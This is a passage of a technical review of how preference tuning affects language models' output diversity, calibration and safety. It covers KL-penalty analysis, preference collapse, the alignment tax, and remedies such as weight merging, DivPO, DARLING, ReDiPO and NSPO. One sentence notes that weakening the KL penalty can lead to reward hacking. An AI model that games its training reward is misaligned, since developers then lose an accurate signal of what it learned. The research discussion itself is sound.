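*H*(π) is the entropy of the model's outputs, a measure of their variety. *H*(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, which is high when the reference model assigns those outputs low probability. The coefficient β scales both terms. A β of 1 would preserve an 80/20 split but would also hold the model close to the reference model. The KL penalty's entropy term protects variety, and without the penalty the model would give only the majority answer, so it is misleading to say that the penalty causes the loss of diversity.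 However, a β small enough to let the reward change the model also makes the entropy term weak.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, examine a different bias, which comes from the reference model. Suppose 70% of people prefer tea to coffee, but when the reference model suggests one of the two, it suggests tea only 10% of the time. At a β of 1, the tuned model suggests tea with probability

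$$\frac{0.1\times 0.7}{0.1\times 0.7+0.9\times 0.3}\approx 21\%$$

The tuned model therefore usually recommends the less popular drink, even though its reward model is perfect. It recommends the drinks in the right proportions only when β is 1 and the reference model gives both equal probability. Replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence doesn't remove the bias.

Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, where a model virtually disregards minority preferences, "preference collapse". Complete collapse requires a reference model that already gives all the probability to one of two answers, and they argue that real models come close. When they generated random pairs of responses with Llama-2-7B, the model often gave one response a far higher probability than the other, possibly because longer texts have much lower probabilities.

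However, this test compares exact wordings. A model can recommend tea in thousands of ways, so the low probability of one long recommendation doesn't show that the model rarely recommends tea. The test probably overestimates how often minority opinions disappear.

Proportional answers aren't always better, either. Slocum and colleagues point out that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the HH-RLHF data and that much of this disagreement may be noise. If so, favouring the majority works like a vote and improves the answers.

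### What a positive β guarantees

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives the standard reply to claims that collapse is inevitable. If β is positive and the reference model gives every output a nonzero probability, the exact solution does too. Language models normally meet the second condition because a softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero.

The guarantee is correct but weak. When rewards run from 0 to 1, training can multiply the ratio between two answers' probabilities by up to *e*^(1/β), which is 2.7 at a β of 1 and about 22,000 at a β of 0.1. In the near-tie example with a β of 0.02, the second answer has a probability of 0.7%, so a set of 16 samples would include it about 10% of the time. If each answer were a single token, sampling with a top-p of 0.95 would remove it.

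A better reply is that the objective can specify any mix of outputs, given the right reward. Suppose a developer wants the distribution *q*, which could be an even spread over all the good answers. Setting the reward to

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

makes *q* the exact solution, as substituting this reward into the formula for π* confirms. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses such a reward to recover a target with two peaks. The form of the objective therefore doesn't force diversity to fall. But this reward has to be higher for good answers that the reference model rarely gives, and an ordinary rater or checking program doesn't know which those are. GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy makes a similar adjustment automatically.

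### Safety against ability

The exact solution describes one objective, whereas Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, looks for a tradeoff in how a model represents information. Young treats the model's internal state as a point in a high-dimensional space and assumes that safety increases in one direction and a given ability in another, with an angle α between them. Training moves the point by at most *B*, which stands for the limit set by the KL penalty. The gain in safety or ability is the distance the point moves in the corresponding direction.

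For a change in ability Δ_C, the largest possible gain in safety is

$$\Delta_S=\Delta_C\cos\alpha+\sin\alpha\sqrt{B^2-\Delta_C^2}$$

Young also defines a tax rate, cos²α for a single ability. Some values show how the formula works:

| Angle α | Safety gain with ability unchanged | Change in ability at the largest safety gain | Tax rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | +*B* | 1 |
| 60° | 0.87*B* | +0.5*B* | 0.25 |
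| 90° | *B* | 0 | 0 |
| 120° | 0.87*B* | −0.5*B* | 0.25 |
| 180° | 0 | −*B* | 1 |

Under the formula, the tradeoff between safety and ability is unavoidable at an angle of 180°. At 0°, both rise together by equal amounts, yet Young describes 0° as the hard case with an unavoidable tradeoff. The tax rate is the same at both angles because squaring the cosine removes its sign, so the rate doesn't show whether ability rises or falls.

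The linear assumptions also fit some of the evidence poorly. If training moved a model in a fixed direction and its abilities responded linearly, each ability would change in proportion to the distance moved. But when Ping and colleagues trained image models on GenEval 2, scores on unrelated prompts first rose and then fell. Yuan's fine-tuned model made more formatting errors partway through training than at the end. Either training changed direction or the relationship wasn't linear. Young acknowledges that the theory holds only near the starting model and that earlier findings consistent with it don't count as evidence for it.

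Under the theory, part of the tax may come from the tasks themselves, since persuasion and manipulation draw on many of the same skills, and part may come from fitting many unrelated features into a limited number of dimensions. The second part should shrink in larger models, so measuring the tax on each task across a family of models of different sizes would help separate the two, though Young doesn't run this experiment. The theory also has few direct implications for diversity or calibration, which are properties of many outputs and may not correspond to a direction.

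### Accurate or realistic restoration

A stronger result exists for image restoration, such as sharpening a blurred photograph. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, consider an original image *X*, a damaged version *Y* and a restored version *X̂* made from *Y* alone. Distortion is the average difference between *X̂* and *X*. Perceptual quality is how closely the distribution of restored images matches the distribution of real ones. The best achievable match at each level of distortion *D* is

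$$P(D)=\min_{p(\hat X\mid Y)} d\big(p_X,p_{\hat X}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(X,\hat X)\big]\le D$$

where Δ measures the difference between two images and *d* the difference between two distributions. A lower *P* means more realistic images. Blau and Michaeli proved that *P*(*D*) can only stay level or rise as the permitted distortion falls, and that this holds for any measure of distortion and nearly any *d*. As *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) explains, a stricter limit on distortion leaves fewer restoration methods to choose from.

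Suppose a damaged image is missing a pixel that was equally likely to be black (0) or white (1). Filling it with grey (0.5) gives an average squared error of 0.25, the lowest possible, but real pixels in this example are never grey. Choosing black or white at random matches the real distribution perfectly but doubles the error to 0.5. No method can both minimize the error and match the distribution perfectly.

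The two measures conflict because different originals can produce the same damaged image. If each damaged image had only one possible original, a method could recover it exactly and score perfectly on both measures. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) describes the extension to compression, where the size of the compressed file limits how much information about the original survives.

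The theorem doesn't apply to most text-to-image generation, because many pictures satisfy a prompt such as "a red bicycle by a canal" equally well, and there is no original to recover. A generator that sampled from all real photographs matching the prompt would have perfect adherence and perfect realism, so the two don't have to trade off. In the study by Astolfi and colleagues, prompt consistency and realism mostly rose together. The theorem does apply when an image model has to reproduce a specific original from incomplete information, as in sharpening or enlarging a photograph.

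Questions with one right answer have a similar structure, since the right answer corresponds to the hidden original. In the calibration example, always choosing the likelier option gives the highest accuracy, 60%, but produces the same answer every time even though the right answer varies. Sampling each option at its true frequency matches the distribution of right answers but lowers accuracy to 52%.

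### When fewer outputs are acceptable

One tradeoff between instruction adherence and diversity follows by definition, because a model that obeys every instruction can't give more different answers than the instructions allow. If someone asks for a whole number from 1 to 100, there are 100 acceptable answers. Asking for an even number leaves 50, and asking for an even multiple of 7 leaves seven. If the number also has to be above 90, the only acceptable answer is 98. Wang, Shen and colleagues make the same point about paths, where the most diverse model with perfect accuracy chooses evenly among the valid steps.

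For the prompt with seven acceptable answers, the whole frontier follows from the definition of entropy. The table gives the largest possible effective number of different answers, which is the exponential of the entropy:

| Share of answers that follow the instruction | Largest effective number of different answers |
|---|---|
| 7% | 100 |
| 50% | 51 |
| 90% | 12.5 |
| 100% | 7 |

No training method can beat these figures. But any variety beyond the seven correct answers comes from wrong ones, so a user who wanted the instruction followed loses nothing of value without it. Quality-filtered diversity doesn't trade off against adherence here, because a model can follow the instruction every time and still use all seven correct answers equally.

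The limit also applies only to repeated answers to the same prompt. Detailed instructions can increase variety across prompts, as when an illustrator specifies a different age, style and setting for each of a hundred portraits.

Many of the measured losses are much larger than this limit requires. An instruction such as "use no commas" still permits a practically unlimited number of texts. Yet on IFEval, which consists of instructions like this, the finished Olmo models' correct answers were clearly less varied than the base model's.

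## How much of the cost can be avoided?

Researchers have tried to prevent or reverse the losses by changing a model's weights, its training objective, its training data or the way they sample from it. If a remedy restores diversity or calibration and nothing else gets worse, tuning didn't have to cause the loss. If another score falls, the remedy may only have moved the model to a different point on the same trade-off curve. For images, the KL penalty in Flow-GRPO and the corrected reward in D²-Align each prevented much of the damage. Results for language models are more mixed, and in several studies the baseline is too weak to show whether the loss was avoidable.

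### Averaging the weights

The cheapest remedy involves no training. Hu and colleagues averaged each weight of a base model with the corresponding weight of its tuned version:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{base}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}$$

A merge weight λ of 0 gives the base model, and 1 gives the tuned one. If a weight is 0.2 before tuning and 0.6 after it, a λ of 0.7 sets it to 0.48. The main results follow an arc between the two sets of weights instead of this straight line, but the two paths give similar curves. These are the scores for Llama-3.1-8B, where MATH is a set of hard competition problems:

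| Merge weight | GPQA accuracy | GPQA ECE | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 31.5% | 0.058 | 32.7% | 0.059 | 7.8% | 5.9% |
| 0.5 | 31.1% | 0.075 | 36.5% | 0.049 | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| 0.7 | 33.0% | 0.065 | 37.5% | 0.054 | 28.8% | 13.0% |
| 0.9 | 32.4% | 0.080 | 37.7% | 0.064 | 39.2% | 15.3% |
| 1 (tuned) | 29.1% | 0.320 | 37.7% | 0.191 | 73.0% | 19.9% |

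On GPQA, the merge at 0.7 beats the tuned model on both accuracy and calibration. The accuracy gain is less certain than the calibration gain, because every version scores close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. On MMLU-Pro, the same merge cuts the calibration error by almost three-quarters and loses only 0.2 points of accuracy. But it follows instructions far less often than the tuned model. Even at 0.9, the merge's IFEval score is little more than half the tuned model's.

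Larger models lose less. At a merge weight of 0.9, the merged Gemma-3-27B scored 77.6% on IFEval, compared with 80.6% for the tuned model, and its MATH score didn't change. Its MMLU-Pro accuracy rose from 47.8% to 49.8%, and its ECE fell from 0.478 to 0.341. That is a good trade-off, though the merged model is still badly overconfident.

Merging also helped with diversity. On NoveltyBench, some merges of Gemma-3-12B had high utility and gave more varied answers than the tuned model. On SimBench, which tests how well a model predicts the spread of answers in groups of people, the best merge scored 20.4, the tuned model 18.2 and the base model 7.7. So base models aren't better at every kind of prediction about people, even though they predicted people's moves in multi-round games better than tuned models did.

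Merging reduced safety most. On ToxiGen, a test of toxic language where higher scores are safer, the tuned Gemma-3-12B scored 86.4 and the base model 43.2. The merge at 0.9 scored 58.2, so moving a tenth of the way back to the base model removed about two-thirds of the safety gain. The same move removed the whole gain for Qwen2.5-7B. All nine Qwen merges scored slightly below the base model, at 57.8 to 59.3 against 60.3, although Hu and colleagues write that no merged model is less safe than its base.

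Merging therefore improves the trade-off between knowledge and calibration. It is unclear whether it also improves the one between instruction following and calibration, because the study doesn't test the obvious alternative, temperature scaling. Temperature scaling divides the logarithms of the option probabilities by a constant, fitted on labelled questions, then converts the results back to probabilities that add up to 1. With a constant of 3, a 95% confidence in one of two options becomes about 73%. Accuracy doesn't change, because the preferred option stays the same, and a developer can apply the method without altering the model's ordinary replies. Hu and colleagues rightly object that it needs labelled data for each task and can't raise accuracy or improve open-ended writing. But for someone who only wants calibrated confidence on multiple-choice questions, it might recover as much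 calibration as merging does, without halving the IFEval score.

### Separating variety from loyalty to the reference model

Slocum and colleagues gave the KL penalty's entropy and cross-entropy terms separate coefficients in a method called Soft Preference Learning:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]+\alpha H(\pi)-\beta H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Raising α increases the reward for variety without increasing the penalty for departing from the reference model. In the earlier example of an 80/20 split among raters, setting α to 0.2 cuts the odds in favour of the majority answer from about a million to one to about a thousand to one. Setting it to 1 gives odds of four to one, which matches the raters' split.

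The exact solution amounts to raising the temperature of whole answers, whereas ordinary temperature acts on each token separately and can change which answer is most likely. Suppose a model starts an answer with "The" 55% of the time and then gives the same good ending 95% of the time, so this answer has a probability of 52%. The other 45% of the time, it starts with "A", which has only one possible ending. A token temperature of 2 lowers the first answer's probability to 43% and raises the second's to 47%. Applying the same temperature to whole answers flattens the distribution but keeps the first answer more likely than the second.

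Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF and plotted each of three quality measures against each of three diversity measures. Soft Preference Learning beat DPO with a raised temperature on all nine plots. On six, it also beat DPO with three common rules for cutting off unlikely tokens. On the other three, a cutoff rule did about as well at some points on the curve. Because the plots show curves for the baselines too, this is good evidence that the method improved the trade-off between quality and diversity for this model.

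In a second experiment, a version of Mistral-7B attempted each maths problem up to 128 times. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hardest school problems, Soft Preference Learning solved 10% more than DPO and 4% more than DPO with a raised temperature. It matched DPO's 128-attempt result with 84 attempts. Greater variety helps when the most likely method fails, but it makes the first attempt worse.

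Training with a higher α also reduced calibration error on MMLU and TruthfulQA below that of the supervised model, with no loss of accuracy. However, adjusting the ordinary temperature should do much the same without retraining, because the answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, which makes token temperature and whole-answer temperature the same.

Quality falls when α gets large. Slocum and colleagues suggest that noise in the preference data may be partly responsible, but the formula points to another reason. With a β of 0.1 and an α of 1, an answer that is a million times less likely than another under the reference model is only about four times less likely before the reward is applied, so the reward has to exclude nearly all the nonsense by itself.

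### Paying more for rare good answers

Soft Preference Learning still leaves a good answer rare if the reference model rarely gave it. GX-Chen and colleagues address this with Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It takes one good answer *z* that the reference model gives often and raises the reward of every other good answer *y* until both have the same probability in the exact solution:

$$\tilde r(y)=r(z)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

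In the earlier maths example, the reference model used one correct method 30% of the time and the other 2%. At a β of 0.1, the rarer method gets a reward of 1.27 instead of 1, and the exact solution then uses each method about half the time.

GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA increased diversity with no loss of quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules. But the method depends heavily on scoring answers correctly. If a scorer wrongly approves a bad answer that the reference model almost never gives, that answer gets one of the largest bonuses. The reference probabilities also apply to exact wordings, so a long answer can get a bonus for its length even if its idea is common.

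Other researchers have changed the divergence itself. *Beyond Mode Collapse* describes a method that adds a matching term to GRPO. For each group of sampled answers, it sets target shares based on their rewards and trains the model towards those shares. When all the answers in a group are equally good, they get equal shares, which counters the drift towards whichever answer is already common. On difficult optimisation problems such as route planning, solution quality rose from 40.1% to 43.9% with text inputs and from 38.4% to 43.1% with images. Those scores measure how close the solutions come to the best available ones, so they show better search but don't directly show more variety.

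*The Choice of Divergence* (2026) also recommends alternatives to the usual KL divergence, because training often improves a model's first attempt while reducing the chance that any of several attempts succeeds. According to *SAGE* (2026), weakening or replacing the KL penalty can widen the range of solutions, but often makes training unstable and leads to reward hacking or worse first attempts. Such a change would increase diversity by giving up performance elsewhere.

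### Choosing different winners

A developer can keep the DPO objective and change the preference pairs. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced DivPO, which samples many answers to a prompt, scores them with a reward model, and uses a threshold ρ to select a winner and a loser. If the scores run from 0 to 10 and ρ is 30%, the winner is the most unusual answer that scores at least 7, and the loser is the most ordinary one that scores at most 3.

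"Diverse Preference Optimization" describes a test in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and a job. Before training, it chose Astrid more than 10% of the time. Across 10,000 attempts, the share of distinct values among valid answers averaged 8.5% after DPO on freshly sampled answers and 54.1% after DivPO. Both trained models gave nearly all their answers in the right format. Raising the original model's temperature wasn't a good way to add variety, because quality fell sharply.

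In a second task, the model listed five words for a story with a given title. With a ρ of 30%, DivPO's lists contained 74.6% more distinct words than DPO's and scored 6.4% lower on the reward model. Lanchantin and colleagues also ran DPO at several values of β and the original model at several temperatures. DivPO was at least as diverse as these baselines at any given reward, so on this task it did improve the trade-off between reward and diversity.

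The advantage nearly disappeared when the original model turned the word lists into full stories:

| Source of the word lists | Distinct words in 16 stories | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 765.6 | 0.1609 |
| DPO | 708.1 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 736.7 | 0.1625 |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 814.4 | 0.1600 |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 921.1 | 0.1528 |

With a ρ of 10%, DivPO lies almost exactly on the straight line between DPO and the original model. Higher values of ρ give more variety but lower reward. So on full stories, DivPO mostly let the researchers choose a balance between variety and reward.

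### Rewarding variety directly

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds diversity into the reward. Its method, DARLING, uses a classifier to check which answers in a group mean the same thing, then multiplies each answer's quality score by the share of the other answers that differ from it. If two of four jokes use the same pun and each has a quality of 0.9, each differs from two of the other three, so its reward drops to 0.6. A joke with a quality of 0.7 that is unlike any other in the group keeps its full 0.7, which is now the higher reward. A unique but nonsensical joke with a quality of 0.1 still gets only 0.1.

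They trained two Llama models on 10,000 real chatbot prompts:

| Model | Training | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Distinct answers on NoveltyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| | GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| | DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 |
| | DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | None | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| | GRPO | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| | DARLING | 80.4% | 4.26 |

The smaller model lost more than half its distinct answers with GRPO, but kept them all with DARLING and had a higher win rate. Li and colleagues sampled from the GRPO and DARLING models at five temperatures, and DARLING had the better trade-off between quality and diversity at both model sizes. On competition maths, DARLING improved both the success rate on the first attempt and the chance of solving a problem within many attempts.

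This is some of the strongest evidence that the tradeoff isn't fixed, but the rise in distinct answers is partly circular, because the classifier used in training learned from the same human labels as NoveltyBench's own classifier. The win rates don't have this problem because they come from separate judge models.

The study also reports no IFEval score, and one of its examples suggests a loss of adherence. A user asked for a single shop that sells leather wallets, without the reasoning. Before training, the 70-billion-parameter model answered "Amazon" all four times. After DARLING, it named three different shops in four answers but added several lines of reasons each time. The answers became more varied, as Li and colleagues say, but the original model followed the instruction better.

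### Bringing back answers from the base model

DivPO and DARLING can only reward answers that the tuned model still produces. Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, took missing answers from the base model instead. Their method, ReDiPO, works as follows:

1. It samples 16 answers to each prompt from the base model and 16 from the tuned one.
2. The tuned model rewrites the base model's answers in its own style while keeping the subject.
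3. Filters remove unsafe answers and those that score well below the tuned model's average for following the instruction.
4. The method pairs answers with similar scores. The winner is the one less similar to its nearest neighbour among the other answers.
5. The tuned model trains on these pairs with ordinary DPO.

Because both answers in a pair score about the same, the main difference left to learn is variety. These are the results before and after training, with distinct answers counted out of ten:

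| Model | Distinct answers | IFEval | Arena-Hard | Harmful requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.56 → 6.00 | 81.7% → 81.2% | 28.8% → 28.5% | 4.2% → 2.9% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 5.57 → 7.43 | 82.3% → 84.3% | 14.0% → 14.0% | 10.4% → 8.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.16 → 7.42 | 74.3% → 68.4% | 19.3% → 18.6% | 22.5% → 19.2% |

The distinct counts rose by 134%, 33% and 44%, which recovered between 55% and 72% of the gap to the base models. Arena-Hard scores hardly changed. IFEval scores held up for Qwen and Olmo but fell by 6 points for Llama. Ordinary DPO on the same prompts lowered Llama's IFEval score even more, to 64.5%, so part of the loss may come from further DPO of any kind on this model. Qwen's score on MTBench, which rates multi-turn conversations out of 10, fell from 7.45 to 7.04.

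When Samuel and colleagues picked the pairs at random for Olmo, the distinct count reached only 5.76, so the gain comes from choosing the more unusual answer, not from training on the filtered answers. ReDiPO measures similarity with a general embedding model, which makes its NoveltyBench gains more independent than DARLING's. The distinct count doesn't measure whether the answers are good, and each result comes from one training run.

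DivPO, tested here as a baseline, left diversity unchanged for Qwen and slightly lowered it for the other two models. Li and colleagues also measured fewer distinct answers after DivPO than before it. On general prompts, DivPO seems to limit the diversity lost in preference tuning without restoring what earlier training removed. On Qwen, a method that weights the DPO loss by the preferred response's diversity produced more distinct answers than ReDiPO on a shared set of prompts (6.83 against 5.88). Its IFEval score was far lower (56.6% against 81.7%), so the method looks much more like a trade of instruction adherence for diversity.

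### Keeping updates away from other skills

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried to protect general abilities during safety training. Each layer of a model multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights *W*. Let the columns of *K* be the inputs that the layer receives when the model reads general text. If an update Δ satisfies Δ*K* = 0, then

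$$(W+\Delta)K=WK+\Delta K=WK$$

and the layer's output for that text doesn't change. Suppose a layer has two inputs and general text only ever activates the first. Training can then change the weights on the second input, which harmful requests might activate, without affecting general text.

NSPO finds the directions that general text barely uses and keeps only the part of each update that lies along them, with no KL penalty. Niu and colleagues tested it on Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They report better results than earlier methods on seven safety tests and almost no loss on seven tests of general ability, including maths, programming and instruction following. It needed only 40% of a public safety dataset.

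If that holds for other models, much of the safety tax comes from updates that change more than they need to. But NSPO's protection is only approximate, because real text uses every direction at least slightly and the method ignores any use below a small threshold. It also covers only abilities represented in the sample of general text. The proof that safety training still works shows only that a small enough step won't make the safety objective worse, which would also be true if the model learned nothing.

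The approach is also better suited to safety training than to preserving diversity. A model can learn to refuse harmful requests without changing how it solves equations, because the two tasks involve different prompts. But a developer who wants better stories without losing variety needs to change the model's behaviour on the same prompts where the method would preserve it.

### What temperature can't restore

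Users can't retrain a model, but they can often raise its temperature. This makes the odds of two plots more even, but it also makes the model more likely to choose a wrong next word. Suppose that at each point in a sentence one token has a probability of 99.9% and a thousand unsuitable tokens share the other 0.1% equally. At a temperature of 1.5, their combined share rises to 9%. Over 50 such points, the chance of avoiding every unsuitable token falls from 95% to less than 1%.

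Undoing a strong preference takes a much higher temperature than that. If training has turned a near-tie between two opening words into odds of 148 to 1, a temperature of 5 brings the odds down to 2.7 to 1, but the unsuitable tokens in the example would then get 98% of the probability. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) examines why sampling rules often fail to restore meaningful diversity and identifies calibration as the bottleneck. A sampling rule uses only the probabilities, so it can't admit a good token while excluding a bad one with the same low probability.

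Jain and colleagues found that raising the temperature adds variety where it isn't wanted. Creative answers remained similar, but on questions with one right answer, higher temperatures and general requests for diversity produced about two different answers across five attempts.

### Asking for several answers

Prompting works better than raising the temperature on some tasks. Verbalized Sampling prompts the model for several answers, each with a probability, then samples one according to those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the prompt "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities." Because the model writes all the jokes in one list, it can avoid repeating itself, which it can't do across separate samples.

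Asking for probabilities may add little to asking for a list of answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared Verbalized Sampling with prompts that ask only for all the answers, and measured how much of the range of possible answers the model covered. With up to 50 answers, adding probabilities changed GPT-4o's coverage from 89.8% to 84.3% with one prompt format and from 68.1% to 68.6% with another. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama, coverage rose from 88.6% to 89.8% and from 72.0% to 79.2%. Comparing Verbalized Sampling only with separate samples would make it look as if the probabilities caused a gain that comes mostly from asking for a list.

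Jain and colleagues got better results by stating what should vary. Their method sorts prompts by type of task, then asks for different plots, methods or views accordingly. On maths problems, asking specifically for different methods produced two or three, while general requests for diversity didn't produce different methods. On questions with one right answer, three commercial models kept giving a single answer. Quality hardly changed for GPT-4o when judges used checklists written for each prompt, but the loss was more noticeable for smaller open models, which put only about half the prompts in the right category.

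If a new prompt brings back varied answers, tuning made those answers unlikely but didn't erase them. Prompting doesn't recover everything, though. In the study by Samuel and colleagues, asking the tuned models directly for diverse answers fell well short of ReDiPO.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Model | Gain | Loss | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, λ = 0.7 | Llama, 8B | GPQA ECE 0.320 → 0.065 | IFEval 73.0% → 28.8% | Base and tuned models; no temperature scaling |
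| Soft Preference Learning | Mistral, 7B | More diversity at equal quality | Worse first attempts at maths | DPO with temperature and cutoff rules |
| MARA | Language and molecule models | More diversity | None reported | Ordinary KL-penalised training |
| DivPO, word lists | Llama, 8B | 74.6% more distinct words than DPO | 6.4% lower reward | DPO at several β; original model at several temperatures |
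| DARLING | Llama, 8B and 70B | Distinct answers 2.08 → 5.49 and 2.31 → 4.26, compared with GRPO | Possibly brevity; no IFEval score | GRPO at five temperatures |
| ReDiPO | Three models, 4B to 8B | Distinct answers up 33% to 134% | IFEval down 6 points on Llama | DPO, DivPO and diversity prompts |
| NSPO | Llama, 8B; Qwen, 7B | Fewer harmful answers | Almost none on general tests | Other safety-training methods |
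| Verbalized Sampling | Llama, 8B; GPT-4o | Coverage changed by −5.5 to +7.2 points | Several answers to write per request | The same prompts without probabilities |

The evidence that training can move the frontier is strongest for DARLING and Soft Preference Learning, because both studies compare whole curves. ReDiPO probably moved it for Qwen and Olmo, since the gains in diversity are large and the losses small, but single points can't rule out that the baseline would do as well with a better setting. The natural test for MARA and NSPO would be to sweep β in the ordinary method, because a stronger penalty also preserves diversity and general ability but lowers reward.

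The main results for DivPO, DARLING and ReDiPO don't include calibration. A model trained to give ten different answers to an open question could still be overconfident about a factual one, and nobody has shown that restoring diversity also restores calibration, or the reverse. Merging improved both diversity and calibration in Gemma-3-12B, but that model also lost most of its protection against toxic language.
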